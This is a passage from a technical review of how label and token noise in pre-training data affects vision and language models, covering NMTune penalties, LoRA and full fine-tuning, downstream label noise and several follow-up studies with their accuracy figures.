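*Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and to as many as 27 million captioned pictures. Linear probing showed the same pattern. Pre-training with 30% noise lowered ImageNet accuracy more for the transformer (from 78.7% to 68.1%) than for ResNet-50 (from 80.0% to 73.1%).

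Chen and colleagues also tested two ways of adapting the network itself. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small matrices inside the network and leaves the original weights fixed, while full fine-tuning updates the whole network. The differences between clean and noisy pre-training shrank with LoRA and shrank further with full fine-tuning. They were no longer prominent for ResNet-50, but a significant gap remained for ViT-B/16. Full fine-tuning can therefore undo much of the damage without any feature penalty, at least in small networks. NMTune is most relevant for people who cannot fine-tune, and Chen and colleagues accept that it may not match full fine-tuning.

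Adding the three penalties to LoRA raised both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy and narrowed the gap between clean and noisy pre-training. LoRA trains the same matrices with or without the penalties, so extra layers cannot explain these gains.

Slight noise also helped with finding and outlining objects in photographs, but the benefit was very small. For four standard methods, 5% noise raised average precision by 0.1 to 0.5 points. In another test, Chen and colleagues put wrong labels only on ImageNet classes that correspond to CIFAR-100 classes. This noise is still synthetic, but it is closer to real labelling errors than uniform noise is. Slight noise still helped on ID tasks, but accuracy began to fall at a lower noise rate on tasks with related classes. OOD accuracy again fell at every noise rate.

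The controlled experiments are also small by current standards. LAION-2B has about 70 times as many images as the largest pre-training set in the follow-up, and its wrong captions are not random swaps. DomainNet may not be a new domain for networks trained on LAION-2B, because web collections overlap with the test images.

### Wrong labels before and after pre-training

Both studies by Chen and colleagues also tested wrong downstream labels by adding symmetric noise to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, after pre-training with and without noise. NMTune beat linear probing when fewer than about 40% of the downstream labels were wrong, but fell behind at higher rates. Chen and colleagues note that the penalties were not designed to resist label noise. NMTune's two added layers also give the classifier more capacity to memorise, and without a test of the layers alone, we cannot tell whether the penalties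 or the extra capacity is responsible.

A result in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) suggests that the decorrelation penalty could contribute. The paper reports that linear classifiers fit wrong downstream labels through the directions in which frozen features vary least. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, a linear classifier on all the features of an EfficientNet-B0 reached 49.0% accuracy. Keeping only the directions of greatest variation raised this to 85.0%, close to the 88.8% reached with clean labels. The 85.0% uses the best number of directions for each run, which someone without clean labels might not find. Random projections to fewer dimensions helped less, so the choice of directions matters as well as their number.

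Keeping every direction worked best with clean labels, so the weak directions contain useful information. But they also let a classifier memorise errors, as in Xue and colleagues' analysis of contrastive features. NMTune's decorrelation penalty is meant to flatten the spectrum, which would strengthen these directions. That should help when downstream labels are correct and hurt when many are wrong, as in the CIFAR experiments.

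### Later penalties and a stricter baseline

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, pre-trained small GPT-2 models on web text mixed with random tokens. A language model learns to predict each token, or unit of text, from the text before it, so random tokens act as wrong labels on meaningless inputs. With 20% random tokens, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. Linear classifiers on the frozen features averaged 71.2% on four text tasks after pre-training without noise and 71.3% after pre-training with it. Noise drawn from a narrow range of tokens did more harm, lowering the average to 69.8% when it made up 5% of the text.

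Their remedy adds slight random noise $\delta$ to the features $z$ and penalises the change in the classifier's gradient:

$$\big\lVert \nabla_\theta L(z) - \nabla_\theta L(z+\gamma\delta)\big\rVert$$

where $\theta$ are the weights of the classifier and $\gamma$ is small. With linear classifiers this added 0.7 points for the model with clean pre-training, 0.2 for the one with 20% random tokens and 0.9 for the one with narrow noise. As with NMTune, a gain on clean pre-training suggests that much of the effect is general.

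Ru and colleagues also tested the penalty on the same five kinds of vision network as Chen and colleagues, again with 14 datasets. It added 1.1 points on average to linear classifiers but only 0.1 to classifiers with extra layers. Their results without any penalty cast doubt on NMTune's gains. For ViT-L, extra layers alone reached 89.12% in their experiments, compared with 87.23% in Chen and colleagues' experiments and 88.57% for NMTune. Their extra layers alone also scored higher than NMTune for Swin-L and ResNetv2, but lower for the other two networks. The 14 datasets may differ between the studies, so this does not show that better tuning would replace the penalties. But the baselines differ between the studies by up to 2.8 points, more than the 1.1 points that the penalties add on average.

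*BA-LoRA* (Chang, Chang and Wu, 2024) applies three similar penalties to the outputs of language models during LoRA training. It rewards the largest 5 or 10 singular values together, much as Chen and colleagues suggested after the failures on Caltech101. The paper reports larger gains for T5, which was trained on noisy web text, than for RoBERTa, whose training text was better curated. This difference would be expected if the penalties repair inherited noise, but the two models also differ in design and training objective. A cleaner test would compare copies of one model that differ only in the noise in their pre-training data, as the ResNet-50 experiments do.

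Another approach, like Ghosh and Lan's, avoids the wrong labels by pre-training on only the noisy dataset's pictures. Szczeinca, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) report in *Pre-Train To Gain* that this did about as well as starting from ImageNet or DINOv2 weights at low noise rates, and substantially better at high rates. It requires the pictures and a new round of pre-training, so it can't help someone who has only a finished network.
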